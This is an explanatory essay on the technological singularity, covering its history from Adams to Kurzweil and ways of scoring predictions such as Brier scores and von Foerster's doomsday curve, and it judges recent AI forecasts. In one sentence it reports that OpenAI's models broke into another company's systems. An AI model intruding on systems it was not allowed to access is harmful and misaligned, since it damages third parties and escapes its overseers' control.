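# The technological singularity as a cultural narrative: how predictions of superintelligence shape meaning and authority

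## What the technological singularity is and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the name from the early 1980s, and writers have since used it for several predictions. Some writers expect the end of disease and death, others expect the end of humanity, and sceptics doubt that any of this will happen. Scholars of religion, technology and politics also study the singularity as a narrative, an account that orders events into a plot with actors, a turning point and a meaning.

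Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame use the game-playing program AlphaZero as an example of AI that falls short of this, because it can beat its human opponents at chess but cannot order food at a restaurant or negotiate a starting salary. Superintelligence lies well beyond AGI. In an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch quotes to him his working definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field.

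Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in ability that some people expect from this loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three possible loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or speeds up chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory, and Forethought expects AI to take over software work first. If better software were not enough for an explosion, combining it with better chip designs might be.

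### Three claims with one name

People use the word "singularity" for three different claims, which causes much of the confusion about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, separated them in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The first, accelerating change, is that new technology helps people make more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The second is the intelligence explosion. The third, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, is that minds smarter than ours will make a future we cannot predict, because predicting what such a mind will do would take an equally intelligent mind.

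Computer chip design could hypothetically go three different ways. In the first, human engineers use each generation of chips to design the next, and chips improve faster and faster for fifty years, but no machine takes over the engineers' thinking. This is accelerating change without an explosion, and an economist could forecast most of it. In the second, chips barely improve for decades, until a program learns to redesign itself and within months reaches a physical limit that engineers had calculated long before. This is an explosion without a long acceleration before it, and everybody knew where it would end. In the third, slow, steady work produces one machine far cleverer than any person, but it is too expensive to copy and cannot improve itself. Nobody can guess what it will do next, even though nothing has accelerated or exploded.

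Yudkowsky thought the modest versions of the three claims supported one another, while the bold versions contradicted one another. Someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 assumes that it will continue unchanged after machines surpass people. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion expects progress to depart from the trend at that point, and someone who believes in an event horizon denies that anyone can predict what happens at all. Yudkowsky also complained of a "dreaded fourth meaning", the impression among newspaper readers that some nerds have invented a religion.

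### From Adams to Kurzweil

The oldest text in this line is *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904 from the autobiography of the American historian Henry Adams. It tries to measure how fast history was moving and doesn't mention thinking machines. Adams roughly estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He then tried the same rate on steamships. A traveller in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that for every decade gave 234 horsepower in 1835, which he found accurate enough. At this rate, he wrote, every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". He thought the human mind had always kept up so far, but now "it would need to jump".

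Adams later put dates on the jump. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", a 1909 essay collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he supposed that human thought changes phase abruptly, as water does when it turns to steam, and that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years had led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would last the square root of 300, which he gave as about seventeen and a half years, and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would follow and bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the limit would come in about 2025.

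The result of this calculation depends on the unit of time, so better data could not fix it. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, the square root of 3,600 is 60, and 60 months is five years, so the same rule applied to months ends the electric phase in 1905. Adams did not rely heavily on his formula. He had written in 1904 that any other "would do as well", and in 1909 he left the real values to the physicists. He also left open whether thought would settle into a long stationary period or change as completely as a worm that becomes a butterfly. He contributed the idea that the intervals between great changes shrink until they run out, at a date his younger readers could expect to see.

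The word "singularity" entered the subject through the mathematician John von Neumann, but the evidence for this is a single sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his friend Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, for example by growing without limit. Ulam did not make clear which of the two men chose the word. In a letter accompanying a draft of the obituary, he called the text hasty and still uncorrected.

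His sentence doesn't mention machine intelligence or explain what would cause the break. Von Neumann came closer to a cause in *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 article in Fortune. He argued that industry had been able to accelerate safely since the mid-eighteenth century because it could keep spreading over more territory, but that this room had now run out and the world had become "both undersized and underorganized" for its technology. Von Neumann thus added to the idea a limit beyond which ordinary life could not go on, but he was still describing the acceleration of technology in general, as Adams had.

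I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the mechanism that most later versions use. At first he based his argument on cost. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, people could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and with a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, by which Good meant one far faster than any before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

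Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument shorter and more general. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. It would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, most likely with a very large artificial neural network that learned partly by positive and negative reinforcement. He valued the machine at a million times the worth of the economist J. M. Keynes to the world, which another author had put at £100,000 million or more,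 but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises show that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better, or how hard the next step would be. An explosion also requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, a condition Yudkowsky illustrates by comparison with nuclear fission. If each leads to only half an improvement on average, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) never exceeds 2 and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, growth continues until it reaches a physical limit. In 1962, Good had acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he judged it "odds on" that it had none.

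Vinge, a novelist, took up Good's idea and asked what anyone could say about the world after such a machine. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, reproduced in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt the effect, because to set a story more than a century ahead, they had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

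Ten years later, Vinge set the idea out in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He saw four routes to superhuman minds: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He used an analogy with evolution to explain how fast change would follow. People can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can by letting animals live or die. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

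Vinge credited earlier thinkers but was careful to say how his view differed from theirs. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essential point. Good had understood how machine intelligence could run away but still treated the machine as a tool. Vinge replied that it would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He added the idea of a horizon beyond which a new reality would rule and we could not predict events, but he still described some of that reality, including minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate much faster than speech allows. He seems to have thought that the details cannot be known but that some general features can be guessed reasonably well.

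The inventor Ray Kurzweil revived the extrapolated curve, with computing in place of coal. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that any evolutionary process uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. On this view, Moore's law, the regular shrinking of the components on a chip, is only the latest instance. He expanded the argument in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he counted four earlier computing technologies that had also delivered exponential growth. He added that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days at MIT and would do so again in 25 years. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, or one every sixteen months over the forty or so years since he was a student and one every ten months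 over the next 25. Kurzweil therefore expects the growth rate itself to rise.

Critics such as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig object that improvement in a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then flat. Kurzweil agrees that this is true of any single technology but expects a new one to take over each time. The four earlier technologies are important to his argument because they show that this has happened before.Curves can't establish whether there will be another successor, because that depends on physics and engineering.

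Kurzweil's singularity also differs in kind from Vinge's because it is a period with predicted events and dates. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), published in The Futurist, he defined it as a future time of change so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence, as people combine their brainpower with that of machines. His account also gives the cosmos a purpose. He predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

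### How the word went out of use and came back

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers observed that people now often used "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion. Soon afterwards, those closest to the idea began to drop the term. The Singularity Institute, which had organised a yearly Singularity Summit since 2006, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. A year later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom complained that people had used the term "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had gathered techno-utopian, almost millenarian overtones. He used "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead because he considered them more exact.

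Bostrom knew those overtones first-hand. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, some two decades earlier he had joined the transhumanists, a "quasi-utopian movement" whose members looked forward to what they called the Singularity. The change of vocabulary did not convince everybody. The *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) still linked the book to the singularity, which it called "a new religion for the areligious". The term "AGI" met less resistance. It refers to a level of ability that engineers can try to build and test for, and people can use it without taking a view on what comes afterwards. This suited companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI when they declared AGI their aim.

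In 2026 the heads of these companies revived the term "singularity". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said in July that the singularity had arrived. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said humanity is in its "foothills".

### Two ways to read these texts

A dated forecast specifies an event, a deadline, a probability and a test for whether the event happened. Good and Vinge both come close to making one. Vinge described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever wake up. Readers can therefore check his prediction and count a missed date against his reasoning. But reading the two papers as forecasts does not explain Vinge's announcement that "the human era will be ended",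 or Good's first sentence, which makes the survival of man depend on building the machine early. In those statements, Vinge and Good tell people what they are facing and what they ought to want.

Someone who reads the texts as stories can use these sentences to ask why Adams's American of the year 2000 had to be "a sort of God", or why Good expected a machine to rescue the species. This reader learns nothing about whether the machine will come, and risks thinking that finding a plot in a prediction refutes it, although things that make a good story do sometimes happen. What do we gain and lose by reading predictions of superintelligence as stories, and what by reading them as forecasts?

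## How to tell a forecast from a story

A dated forecast needs four parts: an event, a deadline, the numerical probability the forecaster assigns to the event happening by then, and a test. The test is a rule, fixed beforehand, that a stranger could use to decide whether the event happened. A forecaster who leaves out the deadline can always answer critics with "not yet", and one who leaves out the test can argue afterwards about what the words meant.

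Leaving out the probability does less obvious damage. A farmer who hears "rain tomorrow" can't tell whether the forecaster has a hunch or is nearly certain, and may need to act differently in each case. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value". A forecast in plain language can still be checked. *Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, lists worded five-day outlooks among the forecasts that people can check by sorting them into categories.

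The usual way to score such forecasts comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that forecasters could not game. In its common form, the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own scale runs from 0 to 2.) Scores mean most as an average over many forecasts. In Brier's example it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on his scale. Someone who had said "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, so this forecaster knew something about which days would be wet.

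Scoring forecasts by their squared error, where lower is better, rewards honesty. If someone privately thinks an event is 70% likely but announces a probability p, their expected score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². This simplifies to (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest when p is 0.7. Announcing certainty that the event will happen raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. Scoring can also reveal overconfidence. In one series of 85 rain forecasts, when the forecaster gave a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

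### Scoring "the singularity is near"

In the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, "near" meant forty years. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reached his date largely by extrapolating hardware trends and guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. Most people who repeat the claim that the singularity is near don't say what they mean by it, so anyone who wants to judge whether it came true has to fill in the missing details.

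One translation might give a probability of 0.7 that, by 31 December 2030, an AI system will design, train and test a successor better than itself, with no person making any of the research decisions. Three auditors, named in advance, would read the developer's logs, give both systems the same unseen exams, and decide by majority whether the event had happened. Other people could state their own probabilities for the same event, and would score as follows.

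| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

When forecasts are scored against outcomes, a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance gets the same score whether or not it happens. Saying 99% instead of 70% improves the score very little if the event happens and worsens it a lot if it doesn't. A single result proves little about any forecaster, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should fail to happen about three times in ten. This makes predictions of the singularity very hard to judge, because it can happen only once. To build a record, forecasters have to predict smaller steps along the way.

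The translation also loses most of what the sentence meant. The singularity is supposed to make change too fast to foresee or steer, but the auditors would check only for recursive self-improvement. They could confirm that it had happened even if the successor was only slightly better and nobody outside the company noticed. They could also rule it out because a few engineers still approved the experiments, even if AI had drastically changed the world that year.

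Tests can recover some of the lost meaning. To test "too fast to foresee", somebody could ask the same panel a hundred yes-or-no questions about the coming year every January. If the panel's average score worsened to 0.25, the score anyone can get by answering "50%" to everything, its members would have lost their foresight. "Too fast to steer" is harder to test, because people disagree about where to go and who should steer. No test can recover the urgency of the original claim, "The singularity is near", which listeners take to mean that one great event is coming, that it concerns them, and that they should get ready.

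### What a story does with a prediction

That urgency comes from reading the sentence as a story. In its plot, machines improve until they overtake the people who made them. The characters are the inventors, the machines and the rest of humanity, and the turning point is the singularity. Depending on who tells the story, the moral may be to prepare, to hurry or to stop.

Stories and forecasts succeed in different ways. A story can guide people to act better than they otherwise would, unite a group around a common purpose, or persuade outsiders to give money, votes or attention. It can do the last two even if it is false. Guidance depends more on truth, because people who prepare for a danger that doesn't exist waste their effort. Still, a story that gets details wrong can send people in a sensible direction.

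Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that narratives about AI influence which questions people think of asking, and eventually how they design, use and regulate the technology. He is also sceptical about forecasts. He argues that projecting past weather data forward can work because weather obeys physical laws, but a projection from social data comes true only if the future is exactly like the past. His example is software meant to predict for the police where crimes would occur, some of which was right less than one percent of the time. His claim about social data seems too strong as a general rule, since insurers predict next year's car accidents well enough to stay in business, and a forecaster who says "70%" has already allowed for surprises. But it is a fair warning to anyone who predicts a date by extending a historical trend.

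A prediction can serve as a forecast, a story, or both. A mayor who says that the river will probably flood by Friday makes a claim that people can check on Saturday, and also tells them to leave. It is therefore more useful to ask what somebody is doing with a prediction, and to judge it by the standard for that use, than to sort texts into forecasts and stories. Some predictions make this difficult, and the most famous of them reached its predicted date last month.

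### The population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot announced that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and published the paper in Science. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* said that von Foerster was no mystic with a "shattering revelation" and had reached his conclusion "with earnest and scholarly equations".

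Their argument begins with how populations grow. When food is unlimited and nothing else interferes, each member of a population adds new members at a constant rate, which gives exponential growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete as they get crowded, so their growth slows and levels off. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that people were different because they can communicate. They form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and more people means a stronger player. On this view the growth rate per person rises with the number of people. If it rises in proportion, total growth depends on the square of the population (dN/dt = aN²), and the solution of that equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Fitted to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, the curve was

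N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the remaining time halves. From 1960, the first doubling would take about 33 years, the next about 17 and the one after that about 8, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of 2026. Adams's shrinking phases of history had run out in the same way.

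| Year | People according to the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | about 3 billion |
| 1994 | 5.64 billion | about 5.7 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion |

The choice of Friday, November 13, 2026, was partly a joke. The fit gave 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, which is too imprecise to identify a month or a day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had chosen his own birthday. According to a Science account reposted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), the New York Times reported in 1960 that he had looked for a suitable date near the middle of the range and found a Friday the thirteenth.

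Demographers disliked the paper. They correctly pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than it takes to carry a baby, so the number can never become infinite. But the formula's doubling time falls below nine months only in the last year and a half, so this objection doesn't affect its forecast of 26.6 billion people for 2020. One critic, the public health expert Harold Dorn, predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable. Dorn's own forecast did badly, since Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that at the halfway point in 1994 there were more people than the curve required.

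The formula failed because people began to have fewer children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The curve kept fitting for another thirty years because the formula required growth of only about 1.5% a year in 1960, and real growth was faster, so the population had got ahead of the curve. The required rate then rose to 2.1% in 1980, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020, while the real rate fell. Judged on total population, the formula would have looked accurate until the early 1990s, but a check of its central assumption, that growth per person rises with population, would have shown a problem by about 1980.

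Von Foerster and his co-authors thought their extrapolation was safe. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the same formula and the evidence of his day, could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own forecast extended the data by only 4 percent, but the biggest change in human fertility on record happened in that period. For fun, they also ran the curve backwards, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

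Von Foerster's "doomsday" paper is an unusual forecast. It has an event, a deadline and an obvious test, but its headline claim is conditional. If the population had kept growing as before, the rest would have followed by arithmetic. All the uncertainty was about whether that growth would continue, and the paper gives no probability for it. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, thinks it is a mistake to score the paper as a forecast. Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster, who meant it as a tongue-in-cheek way of saying that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

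The paper partly supports Rocha's view. Its last page calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, and says this would mean roughly halving the birth rate. But the authors also wrote, with no sign of joking, that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. They seem to have wanted both the authority of a calculation and the freedom of a parable. Readers can fairly check the published numbers for years that have now passed, and also ask whether the paper worked as a parable.

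The paper certainly got attention. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that most readers get lost in the mathematics, and that the theatrical date "pulled the analysis along with it". It is much less clear whether the paper guided anybody. The birth rate did fall by about half, as the authors had wanted, and their curve failed as a result. But the fall is not evidence that their warning worked. In Cohen's view, people simply chose to have fewer children, whereas the measures mentioned in the paper include legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

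Shendruk concludes from about 280 dated doomsdays, the earliest from the years 66 to 70, that they are "poor guides to the future, but great records of the moments that produced ...". Her list strongly supports the claim that they record their moments, since it includes fears of nuclear war after 1945 and of computer failure in 2000. The claim that they are poor guides to the future should be treated with some care, because nobody would have survived a correct prediction to compile the list, so it could only contain failures.

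### Newer curves, same shape

Several people have since fitted the same kind of curve to technology. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took a list of 27 milestones that Kurzweil had borrowed from Theodore Modis. It runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity at any date. Korotayev found that a hyperbola fits almost perfectly:

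y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year. A separate list of 20 milestones by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave nearly the same equation and a date of 2027. Modis and Panov had worked independently and had not used a single source in common, which Korotayev took as a sign of a real regularity in the history of life and civilisation.

The apparent acceleration could also come from how people compile lists of milestones. Suppose each milestone on a list is half as old as the one before. After a milestone of age A, the next one comes A/2 years later, so milestones arrive at a rate of 2/A per year. This is Korotayev's equation, including the 2, with the compiler's own time in place of 2029. On Modis's list, each milestone is on average a little less than half as old as the one before. People know their own century in more detail than the Bronze Age, and the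 Bronze Age in more detail than the Jurassic, so a list made at any time would tend to follow this pattern and point to a date close to when it was made. Adams, for example, chose his phases in 1909 and arrived at 1921.

The agreement between Modis and Panov shows that neither rigged his list, but both lists are biased because both men were looking back from around 2000. History may well have accelerated, and the last two centuries clearly changed more than the two before. The fit is still poor evidence for the date of a singularity. Moving that date by thirty years makes no visible difference to how well the curve fits a milestone 200 million years old, so the predicted date depends on the last few entries.

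Korotayev thinks 2029 more likely marks an inflection point than an explosion, with change slowing down over the long term afterward. Kurzweil looks at practically the same curve and expects people to merge with machines. The equation cannot settle their disagreement because it stops producing values at the point they disagree about, so both have to base their predictions of what follows on something else.

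In February, as a joke, Pedersen (2026) fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress to predict the date of the singularity. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* gives the result as 18 July 2034, to the millisecond, with a countdown. Pedersen was more open about the weaknesses of the exercise than most people who do it seriously. The measures were scores on the MMLU knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written with an AI assistant, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

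When Pedersen looked for one date that fit all five measures, the best fit was always at infinity, because a hyperbola with a very distant peak is practically a straight line. Only the count of papers curved towards a definite date, so Pedersen used that count and ignored the other measures. A reader then found errors in three of the test scores. Pedersen corrected them, but the date did not change because it depended only on the count of papers.

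Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while people "are freaking out about it" faster and faster. The paper count fits the second claim, but the first does not follow. MMLU scores cannot rise above 100%, so they could never have risen towards infinity, however fast the machines improved. Pedersen also fitted the logarithm of the text-per-dollar figures, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth.

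The most precise date anyone has given for the singularity is 18 July 2034. Pedersen explains that on that date the trend will either break through into something new or level off. These are the only possible outcomes, so the claim predicts no particular event, and no observation on the day could count against it.

### "In the singularity" and "on the eve" of it

Sam Altman's statements have the opposite problem, since they concern an enormous event but come with hardly any date. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him as saying on the podcast Relentless, released on 25 July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December, in an episode of The a16z Show, he said people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, the two statements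 conflict, because the singularity cannot have begun by July and still be about to begin in December.

Altman may have changed his mind, but he was more likely using the word loosely. Whether his July 2026 statement could have been proved wrong, and how, depends on what he meant. ABC News explained the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes hard to control. If he meant that strictly, someone with access to OpenAI's records could have checked whether its models were producing their successors without people directing the work. His later remarks suggest that they were not. In December he spoke of what might happen if "we push the button on full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, as something still to come. If he meant any period of very fast progress in AI, he was right in July, but he could have said the same in several earlier years.

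The December statement is harder to refute because "eve" sets no time limit. Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near* that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date, and that Altman mentioned 2029 only to say that he couldn't predict it with confidence. The claim still has some content, because everyone would agree that Altman had been wrong if AI stopped improving tomorrow and the world looked much the same in 2076. But vague claims rule out so few outcomes, and take so long to be proved wrong, that the speaker runs almost no risk.

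Altman made more definite predictions on the same podcast. He expects colds to disappear, though he didn't say when. He also said that AI models good at advanced mathematics would soon find serious flaws in the cryptography that protects data. This second prediction has a recognisable event and a short timescale. But on 5 December, the day before the episode came out, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the cryptography behind internet security. A forecaster deserves credit for predicting an event only if he did not already know about it, and Altman runs OpenAI.

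In July, Altman used the word "singularity" to promise something "hugely positive", days after OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. He also called some rival companies' visions of the future terrifying. In December he used the word to argue that AI laboratories need common limits on how fast AI may improve itself, a conclusion he said he had reached with regret. A podcast guest has no duty to talk in probabilities, but Altman was proposing a rule for an entire industry, and the people bound by it can reasonably ask how anyone would know when to apply it.

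### Warnings that nobody can score

There is a good case that focusing on scores misses what predictions are for. People often act sensibly on vague warnings, as when they fit smoke alarms without knowing when a fire might start. Brier acknowledged the old complaint that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful. If a disaster has a true probability of 1% in a given year and doesn't happen that year, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. The difference is too small to notice, but the second forecaster understated the danger tenfold, and people who trusted that figure may not have bought insurance.

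A scenario describes in detail one way things could go, and each added detail makes it less likely to come true as a whole. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Anyone who scores it as a forecast will therefore probably mark it wrong. The scenario can still be useful, because people who have rehearsed one emergency often cope better with a different one, and because it may reveal a weak point nobody had thought of.

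A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking, on average, when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. A smoke alarm costs perhaps a ten-thousandth of a house, so it is worth buying if the chance that it will save the house is above 0.01%. Nearly any believable warning is enough to justify buying one, and a more precise probability wouldn't change the decision. But if a precaution costs a third of what it protects, the decision depends on whether the probability is 20% or 50%, and a vague warning doesn't help.

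Limits on AI self-improvement may or may not be justified. If Altman is right about what the next models will invent, delaying them would mean giving up large benefits, so the decision depends heavily on how likely the harm is. He said only that his confidence that full recursive self-improvement will go well for people was "not super-high". Someone who thinks the possible loss is human extinction will answer that even a small probability of it justifies delay, and that demanding a scorable forecast first is a way of doing nothing. This argument holds if the probability is high enough that the expected loss exceeds the benefits given up.

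But the same answer works for every sufficiently frightening story. Shendruk observes that today's prominent warnings rarely have dates and use the language of risk, such as "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. People often give that number without a deadline or a test. People also warn about nuclear war and climate change, and a government that tried to act fully on every warning would run out of money and attention. To decide which threat to deal with first, it has to compare how likely they are, using at least rough probabilities from people whose earlier estimates it can check.

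## How the dated predictions have fared

Vinge and Kurzweil both named years, so people can check their predictions. Neither gave a probability, and both made more than one claim.

### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge set two deadlines in his 1993 paper. In the abstract, he predicted the "technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, which means by March 2023. In the main text, he gave a window of 2005 to 2030 for the creation of superhuman intelligence itself. He named the years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and "within thirty years" never expires if people keep repeating it.

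Vinge missed his first deadline, since nobody had a superhuman intelligence in March 2023 or knew for certain how to build one. A defender could argue that he predicted only the means to create one and that the methods behind today's systems already existed, but nobody could have confirmed at the time that those methods were enough.

The second window has four years left. AI has overtaken people in parts of mathematics, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). It also often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is still unreliable at other work, including much of AI research. Vinge also expected an "intellectual runaway", preceded by "true technological unemployment". The runaway hasn't happened, and Todd notes that AI has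 not yet had large effects on employment or GDP.

The years without a singularity count slightly against Vinge's prediction. Suppose a reader in 1993 took "surprised" to mean a 5% chance before 2005 and a 5% chance after 2030 or never, and spread the other 90% evenly over the 26 years between. If the event has not happened by the end of 2026, about 14 of the original percentage points remain for 2027 to 2030, and 5 for later or never. With no other evidence since 1993, the reader would then put the chance of later or never at about 27%.

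Kurzweil's nearer prediction is that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives it as an example of a prediction that people can check without rewording it. That is a little generous, because the test has easy and hard versions. In all of them, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. Turing himself expected machines to fool about 30% of judges after five minutes by the year 2000. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a five-minute version in 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular kind of person, for the human 73% of the time. On this version, Turing's date was about 25 years too early, and Kurzweil's prediction came true four years before his deadline. But in 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would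 pass a much harder version, with two-hour interviews, and that bet runs until the end of 2029.

Kurzweil also meant human-level AI more generally, and this has not arrived if it means matching people across most kinds of mental work. For two decades most AI researchers thought his date was early, and some leading ones now think it is late. His 2005 book made a much bigger prediction for 2045, that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. Being right about 2029 would be little evidence that he is right about 2045, because the second prediction depends on what happens after machines catch up.

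### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested Platt's complaint on a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer if there were several experts. He had to use judgement in some cases, since "within thirty years" could mean a deadline thirty years away or a range whose midpoint is fifteen years away.

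Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Such a date suits forecasters, because it is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody will prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They thought this unsurprising, because people become good at prediction through quick feedback, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive.

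They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data, gives a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. If the law held, older people would predict shorter waits, and the correlation would be strongly negative. People may still prefer dates within their own lifetimes, since almost anyone under sixty who says "twenty years" can expect to live that long.

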